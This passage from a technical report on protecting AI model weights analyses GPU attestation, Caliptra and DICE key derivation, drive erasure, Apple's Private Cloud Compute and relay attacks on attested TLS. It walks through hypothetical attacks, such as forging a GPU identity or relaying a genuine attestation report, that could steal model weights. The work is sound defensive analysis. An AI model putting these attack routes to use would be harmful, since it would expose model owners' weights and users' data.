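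Drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation because their measurements did not match the allowed values. The GPUs could still use their identity keys to prove which chips they were. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions in its advisory and tells customers to upgrade.

A customer could not tell a repair from tampering by the mismatch alone. If a mismatch persists in production mode with supported software, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using the system and find a replacement. A customer following that advice might have given up a working GPU.

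The advisory could also encourage the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss a real mismatch. It suggests that customers who see failures before upgrading the driver refer their security teams to it for confirmation that a known hardware change is the cause. But the advisory can't show that a particular GPU has had the repair, and a dishonest operator could cite it to excuse a real mismatch. It is safer to withhold the model key until the GPU passes with the newer driver.

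### What a thief gains from each key

The effects in this table are reasoning from the published design, not reports of actual thefts.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Earlier recorded traffic | How the theft might show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session key | Read and forge one part of one connection's traffic | Readable if it used the same key | Genuine messages fail after a forgery | Reset the GPU and restart the virtual machine |
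| One GPU's identity key | Impersonate that GPU anywhere | Stays unreadable | The same GPU appears in two places | Revoke its certificate and replace it |
| Firmware-signing key | Run altered firmware on GPUs that accept the key | Normally stays unreadable | Measurements match no NVIDIA release | Change the signing key, if the chips allow it |
| Certificate authority's key | Invent GPUs that seem genuine | Stays unreadable | NVIDIA has no record of the certificate | Revoke the authority and recertify its GPUs |

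A thief who uses a stolen session key only to read traffic leaves no trace. Forging a message is riskier, because the receiver advances its message count when it accepts the forgery. The sender's next genuine message then has the wrong count and fails its check. A thief who got the shared secret used to derive the session keys would have every key for the connection.

The GPU uses its identity key only for signing, so someone who extracts the key can't use it to decrypt previously recorded traffic. But they can impersonate the GPU in future sessions.

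A firmware update would not stop a thief who has the GPU's identity key, because it changes the attestation key but not the identity key in the fuses. The thief could still use the identity key to certify their own attestation key for any firmware version, including one NVIDIA has not yet released. The CEK in AMD's original SEV is similar in this respect. If a thief had only the attestation key, a verifier could block them by rejecting that key's firmware version.

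None of the published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that Gu and colleagues list extracts an identity key. TEE.fail did not require one, because the researchers borrowed a genuine GPU's report.

### A fake GPU with a real identity

Suppose a model owner runs a key server that accepts any H100 with approved firmware. An attacker buys a used H100, copies its certificates, and extracts its identity key in a laboratory, which destroys the GPU. The attacker then writes a program that answers the server in place of the GPU. Nobody is known to have carried out this attack.

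| The verifier's check | How the attacker passes it |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root | Uses the real GPU's certificates and signs a new attestation certificate with the stolen key |
| NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU | NVIDIA does not know about the theft |
| The report contains the random number | Copies the number into the report |
| The signature is valid | Signs with the private key that matches the new attestation certificate |
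| The firmware identifiers match | Writes the same approved identifier in the certificate and the report |
| The measurements match the reference values | Copies the values from NVIDIA's reference files |

The reference values don't need to be secret, because they only protect against a genuine GPU running the wrong firmware.

If the key server checks only the GPU, it now sends the model's decryption key to the attacker. NVIDIA recommends that the server also check the CPU and release the key only to a confidential virtual machine. The attacker would then also need a forged CPU report, perhaps signed with the help of a certification key stolen as in TEE.fail. With that report, the attacker could use a borrowed GPU report instead of forging one, unless NVIDIA added the virtual machine's identity to its GPU reports. An attacker with a stolen GPU identity key could get past even that by writing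 any virtual machine's identity into the GPU report.

The attacker might not need the model key. Suppose the confidential virtual machine is genuine and runs the owner's approved software, but the host connects it to the fake GPU. The virtual machine receives the model key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory. It then encrypts them again under a session key shared with the fake GPU and sends them over PCIe. The attacker has that session key and can read the weights, although the model key never leaves the virtual machine.

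This version would take more engineering. The fake GPU would have to imitate enough of the H100's hardware for the driver to work with it. It would also have to produce correct answers to avoid suspicion, perhaps by passing the work to a real GPU. Part of the driver is open source, which would help the attacker.

The attacker can reuse the stolen identity for any number of fake GPUs. A verifier that treats each request separately would not detect this, but one that records GPU identifiers might detect the same H100's identifier on two servers at once. A list of accepted chips, like the one for AMD processors, would also exclude the used H100.

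### The firmware-signing key

An attacker with NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could sign altered firmware that a genuine GPU would accept. That key alone should not let the GPU pass attestation, because altered firmware should produce a different attestation key and measurements that match none of NVIDIA's reference values.

That reasoning holds only if trustworthy code takes the measurements before the altered firmware runs, and the altered firmware can't use the identity key. NVIDIA says firmware never has access to that key, but Gu and colleagues conclude from its patents that SEC2, which runs firmware, can read it. If altered SEC2 firmware could read the key or use it to sign a false attestation certificate, a thief with the firmware-signing key could forge reports from any GPU they controlled.

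Altered firmware could also skip the wipe that follows a reset and read the weights left in HBM, if the GPU had kept power. If session keys survived too, the attacker could decrypt recordings from that session. Whether this would work depends on how much of the wiping the hardware does without firmware, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud don't explain.

NVIDIA would find it difficult to recover from the theft of a signing key. Hopper has fuses that revoke old firmware, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading servers from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. But if revocation works by version number, a thief with the signing key could give altered firmware a high version number, as the researchers who glitched AMD's processor did. NVIDIA would then have to make GPUs reject the key itself, which could be impossible for GPUs already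 sold if their boot ROM recognises only that key.

### The Tegra X1 flaw

In 2018, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA processor in Nintendo's Switch console. The chip has a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB, and the boot ROM did not properly limit the length of one kind of transfer. An attacker could use an oversized transfer to overwrite the memory that determines what code runs next, and so run their own code before the chip checked any signature. The attack required neither NVIDIA's nor Nintendo's signing key. Consoles already sold stayed vulnerable because a software update could not change the ROM.

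The person attacking a Switch usually owned it and wanted to run other software on it, whereas the attacker on a rented GPU could be its operator and the victim a customer elsewhere. The route also differs, because a Hopper GPU gets its firmware from its flash memory and from the driver over PCIe, not through a console's USB port. But the GPU's security processors also have to handle messages and firmware from a machine an attacker may control, so a similar mistake is possible. Such a flaw in the ROM would affect everyone relying on that GPU generation, and an attacker might be able to extract the identity key from any of those GPUs they could get.

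NVIDIA says it has authenticated the firmware of its data-centre GPUs with AES since the Volta generation. AES uses the same key to create and check an authentication code, so if several chips shared that key, an attacker who extracted it from one could have forged firmware for all of them. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection. Hopper added measured boot and a root of trust on the GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also list public-key authentication of firmware in Hopper, with which the chip needs only a public key to check a signature.

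These measures address known kinds of attack, but little public evidence shows how well they work. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud don't explain the countermeasures against the kind of voltage glitch that defeated AMD's boot ROM. Gu and colleagues could not inspect the GPU's boot code, which is proprietary.

### The 2022 theft

NVIDIA has also had signing keys stolen. According to TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware*, NVIDIA said it learned of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. The group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 1 TB of data and leaked about 20 GB of it. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the leak included two certificates for signing Windows drivers and programs. Criminals then signed malware with them, so the leak must also have included the private keys.

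Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. TechTarget warned that users might mistake malware for NVIDIA updates and install it. NVIDIA made all its employees change their passwords. It also added information about the expired certificates to its *Security Notice* (2022) on 8 March, according to the notice's revision history.

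These keys identified NVIDIA to Windows as the publisher of a program and could not have certified a confidential GPU. Both certificates had also expired before NVIDIA sold its first confidential GPU. The stolen data included proprietary source code, which might help someone look for flaws, though that is different from having a signing key.

The theft still matters for GPU attestation because it shows that a stolen key stays useful for as long as verifiers accept it, even if its certificate has expired. NVIDIA's attestation service is stricter than Windows was, since it returns an error for an expired certificate. However, someone who stole a current key could use it until NVIDIA discovered the theft and revoked the certificate.

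### The certificate authority's key

A thief with a certificate authority's key can forge reports without taking a GPU apart. They can generate a new key pair, sign a certificate describing it as a GPU's identity key, and then use the new key as in the example of the used H100.

How many false GPUs thieves could certify depends on which authority's key they stole. With a provisioner's key, they could certify false GPUs under that provisioner. With the key of a model's authority, they could create new provisioners for that model, and with the root key they could create authorities for any model. In its documentation for network switches, NVIDIA describes separate provisioning authorities for its manufacturing facilities. If it does the same for GPUs, a theft at one factory would not expose the others' keys.

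The revocation service might catch some of these forgeries. It has no record of an invented GPU's certificate and could class it as unknown, which NVIDIA's attestation service treats as an error. But under the usual standard for such queries, the verifier identifies a certificate only by its issuer and serial number. A thief with a provisioner's key could therefore give the false certificate a real GPU's serial number, and the revocation service would class it as good. This too is an inference from the design.

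If NVIDIA revoked the provisioner's certificate, every genuine GPU certified by that provisioner would also fail attestation. The GPUs' private keys would still be secret, so NVIDIA could issue new certificates for the same public keys without replacing the GPUs, but to do so safely it would need reliable records of which public keys belong to real chips. Recovering from the theft of the root key would be harder, because every verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate and would need a new one.

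Data-centre operators could prepare for the theft of a maker's signing key by issuing their own certificates. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for doing so, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. When a device arrives, the operator checks it against the maker's certificates and then signs a certificate for its identity key. Verifiers can then rely on the operator's root certificate, so someone who later steals the maker's key cannot use it to add false devices to the operator's fleet. The operator still has to trust the maker's certificates during the first check, and the operator's own key becomes a new target for thieves.

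The operator's certificates would suit a company that runs its own data centre, but they would be of little use to a customer who rents a GPU and does not want to have to trust the operator. The draft therefore also allows a tenant to certify a device. The tenant can choose a key that depends on the device's firmware and configuration, so the certificate stops working if either changes. However, it works again if someone restores the old firmware, so revoking it permanently requires a separate system, which the draft does not cover.

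## Caliptra: an open design for creating, renewing and destroying device keys

An operator's own certificate for a device doesn't help if someone copied the device's secret before delivery. Caliptra, an open-source hardware root of trust, lets the operator add a new secret after the chip arrives. It is a small circuit block, with its own processor and boot ROM, that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips.

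Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project. Its founders were AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware. CHIPS Alliance released version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025, the newest version listed in *Caliptra releases* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

In July 2025, the Open Compute Project said that Google and Microsoft had committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. In *Caliptra*, SemiAnalysis had earlier expected Google and Microsoft to demand the design from all their suppliers of compute, networking and storage chips. No maker appears to have documented Caliptra in an accelerator already on sale, and NVIDIA describes its own security processors and certificates for Hopper.

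Caliptra gives an accelerator chip an identity, records what firmware the chip loaded and signs reports about it. It doesn't encrypt the accelerator's memory, so a GPU with Caliptra could still store model weights in HBM as plaintext.

### From the fuses to the firmware's key

Caliptra uses DICE, a scheme from the standards body Trusted Computing Group. In DICE, each stage of startup derives a secret for the next.

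The first secret comes from a 512-bit seed stored encrypted in the chip's fuses. The encryption stops someone at the factory from using the fuse values directly, but the decryption key is built into the circuits and is the same in every chip of that design. CHIPS Alliance warns that any key built into the circuits loses its value within "a number of quarters", because an attacker can take one chip apart to read it without raising an alarm. Intel's wrapping key may be a shared key of this kind.

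When the chip powers on, the hardware decrypts the seed, derives the first secret from it and clears the seed. The boot ROM then creates the device identity key, which the maker certifies during manufacture. Firmware can't read the private key, because Caliptra keeps it in a "key vault" that only the cipher circuits can access.

The next secrets depend on the firmware:

`K2 = KDF(K1, hash of firmware)`

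K1 is the previous stage's secret, and KDF is a key derivation function, for which Caliptra uses HMAC. Caliptra derives one secret for the first firmware stage and another for the runtime firmware, which keeps running after startup. It generates a key pair from each secret, and the previous stage's key signs the certificate for the new key pair.

A toy function shows the effect, though unlike HMAC it is easy to reverse. Let `K2 = (K1 + h)² mod 97`, where h is the firmware's hash and K1 is initially 20.

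| Firmware | First-stage hash | Secret after first stage | Runtime hash | Secret after runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 27² mod 97 = 50 | 5 | 55² mod 97 = 18 |
| Runtime changed | 7 | 50 | 6 | 56² mod 97 = 32 |
| First stage changed | 8 | 28² mod 97 = 8 | 5 | 13² mod 97 = 72 |

Suppose a bug in the original runtime firmware lets an attacker steal its secret, 18. After an update, the chip uses 32, and in the real scheme the attacker can't compute the new secret from the old one. But an attacker who steals 50 from the first stage can compute the secret for any runtime version that follows it, including future ones. Recovering from that theft requires a new first stage.

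Buhren and Krachenfels had recommended this kind of derivation for AMD's processors.

### Adding a secret after delivery

The device identity key lasts as long as the chip, and its certificate expires in the year 9999. Anyone who copied the seed before delivery could impersonate the chip for its whole life.

Caliptra has two empty 16-byte fuse slots for the owner. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chip mix a value from the owner with output from its own random-number generator and burn the result into a slot. At the next reset, the ROM derives a local identity key from the original secret and the new bits. The original identity key certifies the local one, which certifies the first firmware stage's key.

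Suppose a thief copies a chip's seed during shipping. When the chip arrives, the operator fills a slot in a secure room and records the new local public key. The thief can still derive the original identity key but not the local one. They could use the original key to certify a false local key, so the operator has to reject any local key except the recorded one. The operator also has to make sure the first key it records comes from the chip and not from the thief over the network.

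These certificates have no revocation service of their own, so CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of accepted local keys or to revoke a certificate higher in the chain. The extra secret doesn't help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has filled the slots, such as while the chip is away for repair. A second-hand buyer may find both slots full. A customer who rents the chip benefits only by relying on the operator's list.

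### Firmware signatures and debugging

Before running firmware, the ROM checks signatures from both the maker and the owner. The fuses hold a hash that covers up to four of the maker's public keys for ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel uses for attestation. If a thief steals one of the private keys, the maker can revoke it by burning a bit in each chip, then sign with another key. With four keys, a maker could do this three times. A chip without the burned bit would still accept the stolen key.

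An owner can also burn a hash of its own public keys into the fuses. The chip then rejects firmware without that owner's signature, so a thief would need the owner's key as well as the maker's. But if the owner lost all the matching private keys, nobody could sign an update for that chip.

Caliptra includes the owner's key in the first-stage derivation. When a new owner signs the firmware with a different key, the attestation keys change, and a remote verifier can see who now controls the firmware. Another set of fuses counts security versions, so the chip can reject old firmware even if its signatures are valid.

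Before the debug port opens, Caliptra clears its secrets and replaces the seed with a publicly known value, because an open port would normally give an engineer access to everything inside. Caliptra returns to normal only after a full restart. It also includes the debug state in the first-stage key derivation.

### Signatures that should survive quantum computers

A large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key. A chip whose ROM checks only ECDSA signatures could therefore become insecure during its lifetime. Caliptra 2.x can require a second firmware signature, made with either ML-DSA or LMS, that should resist quantum computers. Its certificates carry both ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures.

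LMS is built from hash functions. Each LMS key is a tree of one-time keys, and in Caliptra a tree has 15 levels, enough for 32,768 (2¹⁵) signatures. The maker can have 32 trees, which allows about a million signatures.

Backing up an LMS key is risky even if nobody steals the copy. If the original and the backup sign different messages with the same one-time key, an attacker may be able to forge signatures. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the trees in several hardware security modules in different places. A fire at one site would then destroy only some of the trees.

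### Which physical attacks count

CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker with full access to the chip's pins and connectors. The attacker may glitch the voltage, measure power use and radio emissions, or pour liquid nitrogen over the package. Attacks that require opening the package are out of scope.

CHIPS Alliance cites Buhren and Krachenfels's attack as an example of what someone in the supply chain could do with almost unlimited time. The main goal is to prevent anyone from extracting secrets while leaving the chip working, because the owner would then receive a chip whose identity somebody else can copy. The fuses should have enough metal shielding that reading them ruins the chip. To protect against glitches, the ROM makes important decisions more than once, and sensors should detect abnormal conditions.

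The integrator, the company that builds Caliptra into its chip, is responsible for much of this work. The Open Compute Project's specification does not cover physical countermeasures, analog circuits, manufacturing tests or certification. Two chips with identical Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist glitching.

The integrator must also make sure the rest of the chip sends Caliptra accurate measurements. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip in its threat table but leaves the countermeasure entry blank. If a GPU's boot code sent the wrong hash, Caliptra would sign it with a genuine key.

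### Audits and published flaws

Outside researchers can inspect Caliptra's circuits and code, but not NVIDIA's boot code. NCC Group (2023), a security company, reviewed an early version of Caliptra for Microsoft, partly to check whether it clears keys from memory after use and whether its defences against fault injection are sound. The review predates version 2.0, which added a larger subsystem that can manage the whole chip's startup.

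In its slides, CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes Caliptra as audited under the Open Compute Project's review programme and as "FIPS 140-3 Ready". FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, and "Ready" does not mean that Caliptra has been certified to it.

Three flaws published in 2026 affect the newer versions. All involve the subsystem, where a neighbouring processor called the MCU runs the chip maker's own firmware. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a programming error that let new MCU firmware skip Caliptra's verification during an update without a restart. Its severity rating is 7.2 out of 10.

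*CVE-2026-11835* (OSV, 2026) describes a flaw in the ROM of Caliptra 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. During such an update, an attacker who already controls the MCU can make Caliptra read its new firmware from memory that the attacker can write to. The attacker can then change the firmware after the ROM verifies it but before the ROM loads it. NVIDIA's Hopper prevents this kind of swap by copying firmware before checking it.

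Attestation still reports the hash of the firmware that the ROM verified. The altered firmware presumably also gets the genuine version's key, since DICE derives that key from the same hash. DICE therefore protects the key only if the chip runs the code it hashed. On a chip with both flaws, an attacker could perhaps use the MCU flaw to get the control that the ROM flaw requires.

The third flaw is less serious. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836*, a permit to open one chip's debug port could also open another's if both chips trusted the same signing service. The attacker would need access to that service, and Caliptra would still clear its secrets before opening the port.

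### When a lost key takes the data with it

When a server loses the memory key it generated at startup, the owner can reload the model from an encrypted file. Losing a key that seals stored data can make that data permanently unreadable. If a company fine-tuned a model inside a TEE and sealed the only copy of the new weights to that server's chip, it would lose the weights if it lost the chip.

A working chip can lose access to secrets too. Caliptra doesn't seal data itself, but a separate security chip called a TPM can withhold a secret unless Caliptra can use a particular key. That key depends on every firmware update since the server started. For example, if a server starts with microcode A and then installs B and C without restarting, its key depends on the sequence A, B, C. After a power cycle, the server starts directly with C, which gives a different key, so the TPM withholds the secret.

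To prevent this, the server can use Caliptra to predict the public key it will have after starting with C, then reseal the secret to that key before restarting. Caliptra can't predict the key for a different version of its own firmware, so the server has to install that version first. If the power fails before the server reseals the secret, the data will stay locked unless the owner has another copy.

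Filling one of the owner's fuse slots has a similar effect, because it changes the local identity key and all the keys below it at the next reset. Doing this before sealing anything is safest.

### Destroying keys to erase drives

Sometimes the owner wants to make the data unrecoverable. Cloud companies often shred old drives because they don't trust the drives' own erase functions. Microsoft, Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed OCP L.O.C.K. so that drives could be reused instead. It is an optional part of Caliptra 2.1 for self-encrypting storage drives. It therefore doesn't protect GPU memory, but it could protect a drive that holds model weights.

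A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores under a media key. Destroying every copy of that key, or every copy of another key that protects it, makes the data unreadable without overwriting the drive. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025) combines several keys to protect each media key:

`epoch key = KDF(hard key, soft key)`

`media-key secret = KDF(epoch key, data key, access-controlled keys)`

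The media-key secret is used either to encrypt the media key or to derive it. The soft key is stored in rewritable memory such as flash. The hard key is derived from a random seed in the fuses and the chip's own secret, and no firmware can read it. To erase the drive, its firmware first destroys the soft key and then burns every bit of the hard key's seed to one. Someone who later opens the drive might recover traces from flash but would find it very hard to recover the old fuse values.

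The maker gives the drive four to 16 fuse slots for these seeds. A drive with four slots can therefore be erased this way four times. After the last erasure, the owner can permanently switch the drive to an all-zero seed. The drive still works, but later erasures depend on destroying the soft key.

CHIPS Alliance assumes stronger attackers for L.O.C.K. than for Caliptra, including governments that steal a drive, take it apart and run firmware signed with stolen keys. An erased drive can resist them because the hard key no longer exists anywhere. To protect a drive that might be stolen before it is erased, the owner can make the media key depend on an access key from a remote server. The drive never stores the access key permanently, so a thief who reads all the fuses and flash still lacks it. The server encrypts the access key for the drive, so the host computer can't read it in transit.

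Making keys easy to destroy also helps saboteurs. L.O.C.K. relies on the drive's ordinary firmware to control who may erase data, and it isn't designed to stop someone with physical access from making the drive unusable.

### Recovery copies and exposure

The illustrative figures below assume that each place that holds a key has a 1% chance per year of losing it and a 1% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent.

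| Arrangement | Chance that the owner loses access | Chance that a thief gets enough to use |
|---|---|---|
| One key in one place | 1% | 1% |
| Copies of one key in two places | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two different keys, both needed | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three shares, any two sufficient | 0.03% | 0.03% |

L.O.C.K. lets a drive require access keys from two or more parties. This makes theft much harder, but the data is lost if any of them loses its key. To let any two of three shares recover an access key, the owner would have to split the key outside the drive, using a standard method called secret sharing.

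If a drive's hard key is gone, no combination of access keys can recover the data. The hard key also depends on the secret in the drive's own chip, so a chip failure makes the data as unreadable as a deliberate erasure does. The owner can protect against both by keeping a second copy of the weights elsewhere, encrypted under a different key.

That second copy remains when the owner erases the drive. To delete a model completely, the owner has to find every copy and destroy its key, then wipe the plaintext weights from any GPU that still has them in memory.

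## Controlling who can touch the machine: Apple, Proof of Cloud and tamper-responding enclosures

Destroying keys protects a drive that its owner has finished with, but a running server has to keep its keys. The memory encryption in server CPUs doesn't stop someone with an interposer, so operators also try to control who can touch the machine. Apple inspects and seals its AI servers and makes it hard to route a chosen user's request to a specific server. Google and an alliance of smaller companies keep lists of processors known to be in guarded data centres. Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs), small computers that banks and certificate authorities use to protect keys, build cases that erase the keys when someone breaks in.

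### Apple's sealed servers

Apple's phones and computers send AI requests that are too demanding for the device to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service launched in 2024 on servers built around Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* includes in its threat model skilled attackers with physical access who can extract data while a server is processing it. Intel and AMD exclude such attackers from theirs. Apple assumes that a few may succeed and tries to make the attack expensive, conspicuous and useless for spying on a particular person.

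At the factory, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside its chips. A user's device won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

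The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) by the accounting firm Ernst & Young describes the last step, in which Apple issues certificates in ceremonies that may cover thousands of servers. Each ceremony requires members of three separate teams, and each server must pass five checks. The ceremony's software also confirms that the offline HSMs have issued no certificates outside these ceremonies. This check would expose anyone who had secretly certified their own server.

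These checks should catch an interposer that someone adds during shipping. An insider who adds one later has to get past the seal and the switch. Apple does not explain in its announcement whether the switch erases keys or only records that someone opened the case.

The user's device encrypts each request to the public keys of servers it has checked. According to Apple, the Secure Enclave ensures that nobody can copy or extract the matching private keys. If so, an attacker has to keep control of a certified server, whereas TEE.fail let attackers take a key and use it on another computer. The Secure Enclave also creates a new random key for the server's data volume at every reboot and never stores it, so data written before a reboot can't be read afterwards.

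### Keeping a chosen user away from a compromised server

An attacker who controls one PCC server would want a particular person's requests to go there. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding the sender's identity from the routing equipment. A relay run by another company removes the device's internet address, and the unencrypted part of the request contains only what the system needs to choose a model.

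Apple still has to know that a request comes from a legitimate device. It uses blind signatures, which let Apple sign a single-use token without seeing the token. In the textbook RSA version, the device picks a token m and a random number r and sends `m·r^e mod n`, where e and n are public. Apple raises this to its secret exponent d and returns the result, `m^d·r mod n`. The device divides by r to get `m^d`, a valid signature on m.

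With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, suppose the token is 5 and r is 2. The device computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends Apple 7, which is 40 modulo 33. Apple computes 7⁷ = 28 modulo 33, and the device divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ is 5 modulo 33. Apple has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't later connect the token to the device that asked for it.

The load balancer, which distributes the work, gives the device a small set of servers, and the device encrypts the request only for those. If there are 10,000 servers, each request goes to a random set of 50, and an attacker controls one server, that server can decrypt 0.5% of requests. If someone sends 200 requests, there is a 63% chance that the server can decrypt at least one. The attacker can't choose whose requests these are, and would have to recognise the person from what they wrote. An attacker who also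 controlled the load balancer could send more requests to the compromised server, but Apple says outsiders could detect this bias statistically.

This arrangement protects users but does little to protect the model's weights. Any server that runs the model holds some or all of them, so a thief can attack whichever server is easiest to reach.

### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the software image of every production release and records its measurements in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without being noticed. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can download the images and run them in a virtual research environment.

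| Claim | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Servers run the published software | Attestation, the public log and downloadable images |
| The published source code matches that software | Source for some components only |
| Private keys can't leave the Secure Enclave | Published firmware, but not the circuit design |
| Only inspected servers receive certificates | EY's audit |
| Imaging and the tamper switch would expose an implant | Apple's word |

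*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the software from source and compare the result. This slows inspection, but researchers can still examine the binaries that the servers run.

The audit is better evidence than Apple's own assurances, though Apple commissioned it. EY found the provisioning controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY did not examine physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix or NEXTDC, whose buildings house some of the servers. Apple expects these companies to record entrances on camera and cancel a departing employee's access within 24 hours, and it reviews their own audit reports once a year.

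Inspection has found a serious flaw. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced that Apple had paid Sentry researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding it. An error in a startup check let Selmanaj write files with the highest privileges and divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine (Belfiore, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, 2026). Sealing the server would not have stopped the attack, because no hardware change was needed.

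### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began running its most demanding AI requests on Google's servers. The servers use Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell. The servers have no Secure Enclave, so a separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys.

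That makes the limits of TDX more important. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several measures to compensate for them. An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, software attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a copied Intel key alone should not be enough to forge it. Apple also requires attestation of the host's firmware and operating system. This should make TEE.fail and DDRop harder to carry out, since both required control of host software, but that is an inference from the design, not a test result.

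Apple said in June that the Google servers would gradually receive the full set of protections during a summer preview. Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented four levels of cloud AI security at a conference that month. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026) reports that only the highest level includes defences against hardware tampering in the supply chain, and that Apple places its own service at that level.

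The service has also become more complicated. A list of topics in Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, includes servers that check other servers on the user's behalf and an agent that keeps limited information between requests. Users then rely on the checking server to reject a bad one, and an attacker has more time to reach information that is kept longer.

### Proof of Cloud: a list of known processors

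Many services can't inspect their own servers and instead accept any genuine processor with up-to-date software. After TEE.fail showed how cheaply someone could copy an Intel certification key, Chuang and colleagues reported that such services were adopting location checks and lists of approved CPUs.

Intel's certificate for each certification key contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which identifies the host. Google has a public registry of its hosts' PPIDs. Verification software from Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, extracts the PPID from the certificate and checks whether the registry lists it. An attacker who copied a key from a processor at home could still sign a valid quote, but its certificate would contain a PPID that Google doesn't list. The attacker can't substitute another PPID without invalidating Intel's signature on the certificate.

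Google vouches for its own registry, whereas entries in the Proof of Cloud Alliance's registry need approval from several members. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* describes this rule and explains that each entry ties a hardware identifier to one machine and one location. The alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website* describes a signed registry that covers Intel and AMD hardware in several companies' data centres. zkVerify (2025), an alliance member, describes a ceremony in which participants used prepared scripts, sent the machines random challenges, verified the TDX quotes as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. A sixth machine was due a few weeks later, so the ceremony covered far fewer machines than Google runs.

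Intel offers a third arrangement, Platform Ownership Endorsements. When the cloud provider installs a server, the server generates an identity that the provider can later reset. The provider signs a statement that this identity belongs to its fleet, and the processor includes the same identity in its quotes. Flashbots prefers this to Google's registry because any provider can adopt it.

All these methods depend on the processor's key staying in the processor.

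| What the attacker has | Result of checking the list |
|---|---|
| A key copied from an unlisted processor | Rejected |
| A key copied from a listed processor | Accepted, wherever the attacker uses it |
| An interposer in a listed server | Accepted, with the correct location |
| A listed server moved to another building | Accepted until someone removes the entry |

An insider needs only a short time with one listed machine to copy its key. The list makes the attack harder to start, but it also makes access to a listed machine more valuable.

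*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger check called Data Center Execution Assurance. It ties the confidential virtual machine to evidence from the host's TPM, which records what software the host started. The verifier can then compare two sources, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as one root of trust from the chip maker and one from the data-centre operator. The design is meant to stop proxy attacks, in which a machine elsewhere passes off a real cloud server's evidence as its own.

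A physical attacker may be able to corrupt the second source too. If the TPM is a separate chip, the processor sends it measurements over a bus, and an interposer on that bus could replace them with false ones. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance* (2026) sets out a defence for data-centre servers. It was still a release candidate in May.

### Attested TLS: genuine evidence on the wrong connection

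Even an accurate report from a listed machine is useless if the user is connected to a different one. Web connections use TLS, which begins with a handshake where both sides agree on session keys. Attested TLS adds the server's attestation report, and many designs send it during the handshake.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his co-authors analysed these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break its guarantees. Sardar (2026) distinguishes two attacks. In a diversion attack, a connection goes to a compromised machine instead of the intended server. In a relay attack, the wrong machine presents another machine's genuine report as its own.

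In a relay attack, the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. To prevent this, the attestation report has to contain something that binds it to the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that the researchers tested seven such bindings and none prevented the attack.

One of the seven, which IETF documents attribute to Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, puts the client's TLS nonce in the report. Because the nonce is public, a dishonest operator can exploit this design by running a fake server with a valid web certificate for the service. When the client connects and sends its nonce, the fake server opens its own connection to a genuine TEE and sends the same nonce. The TEE produces a report containing that nonce, and the fake server forwards it to the client. The client finds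 approved software and the right nonce in the report, then sends its prompt encrypted with session keys that it shares with the fake server.

The report in this example may come from a processor in Google's registry, so checking the PPID would not expose the fake server.

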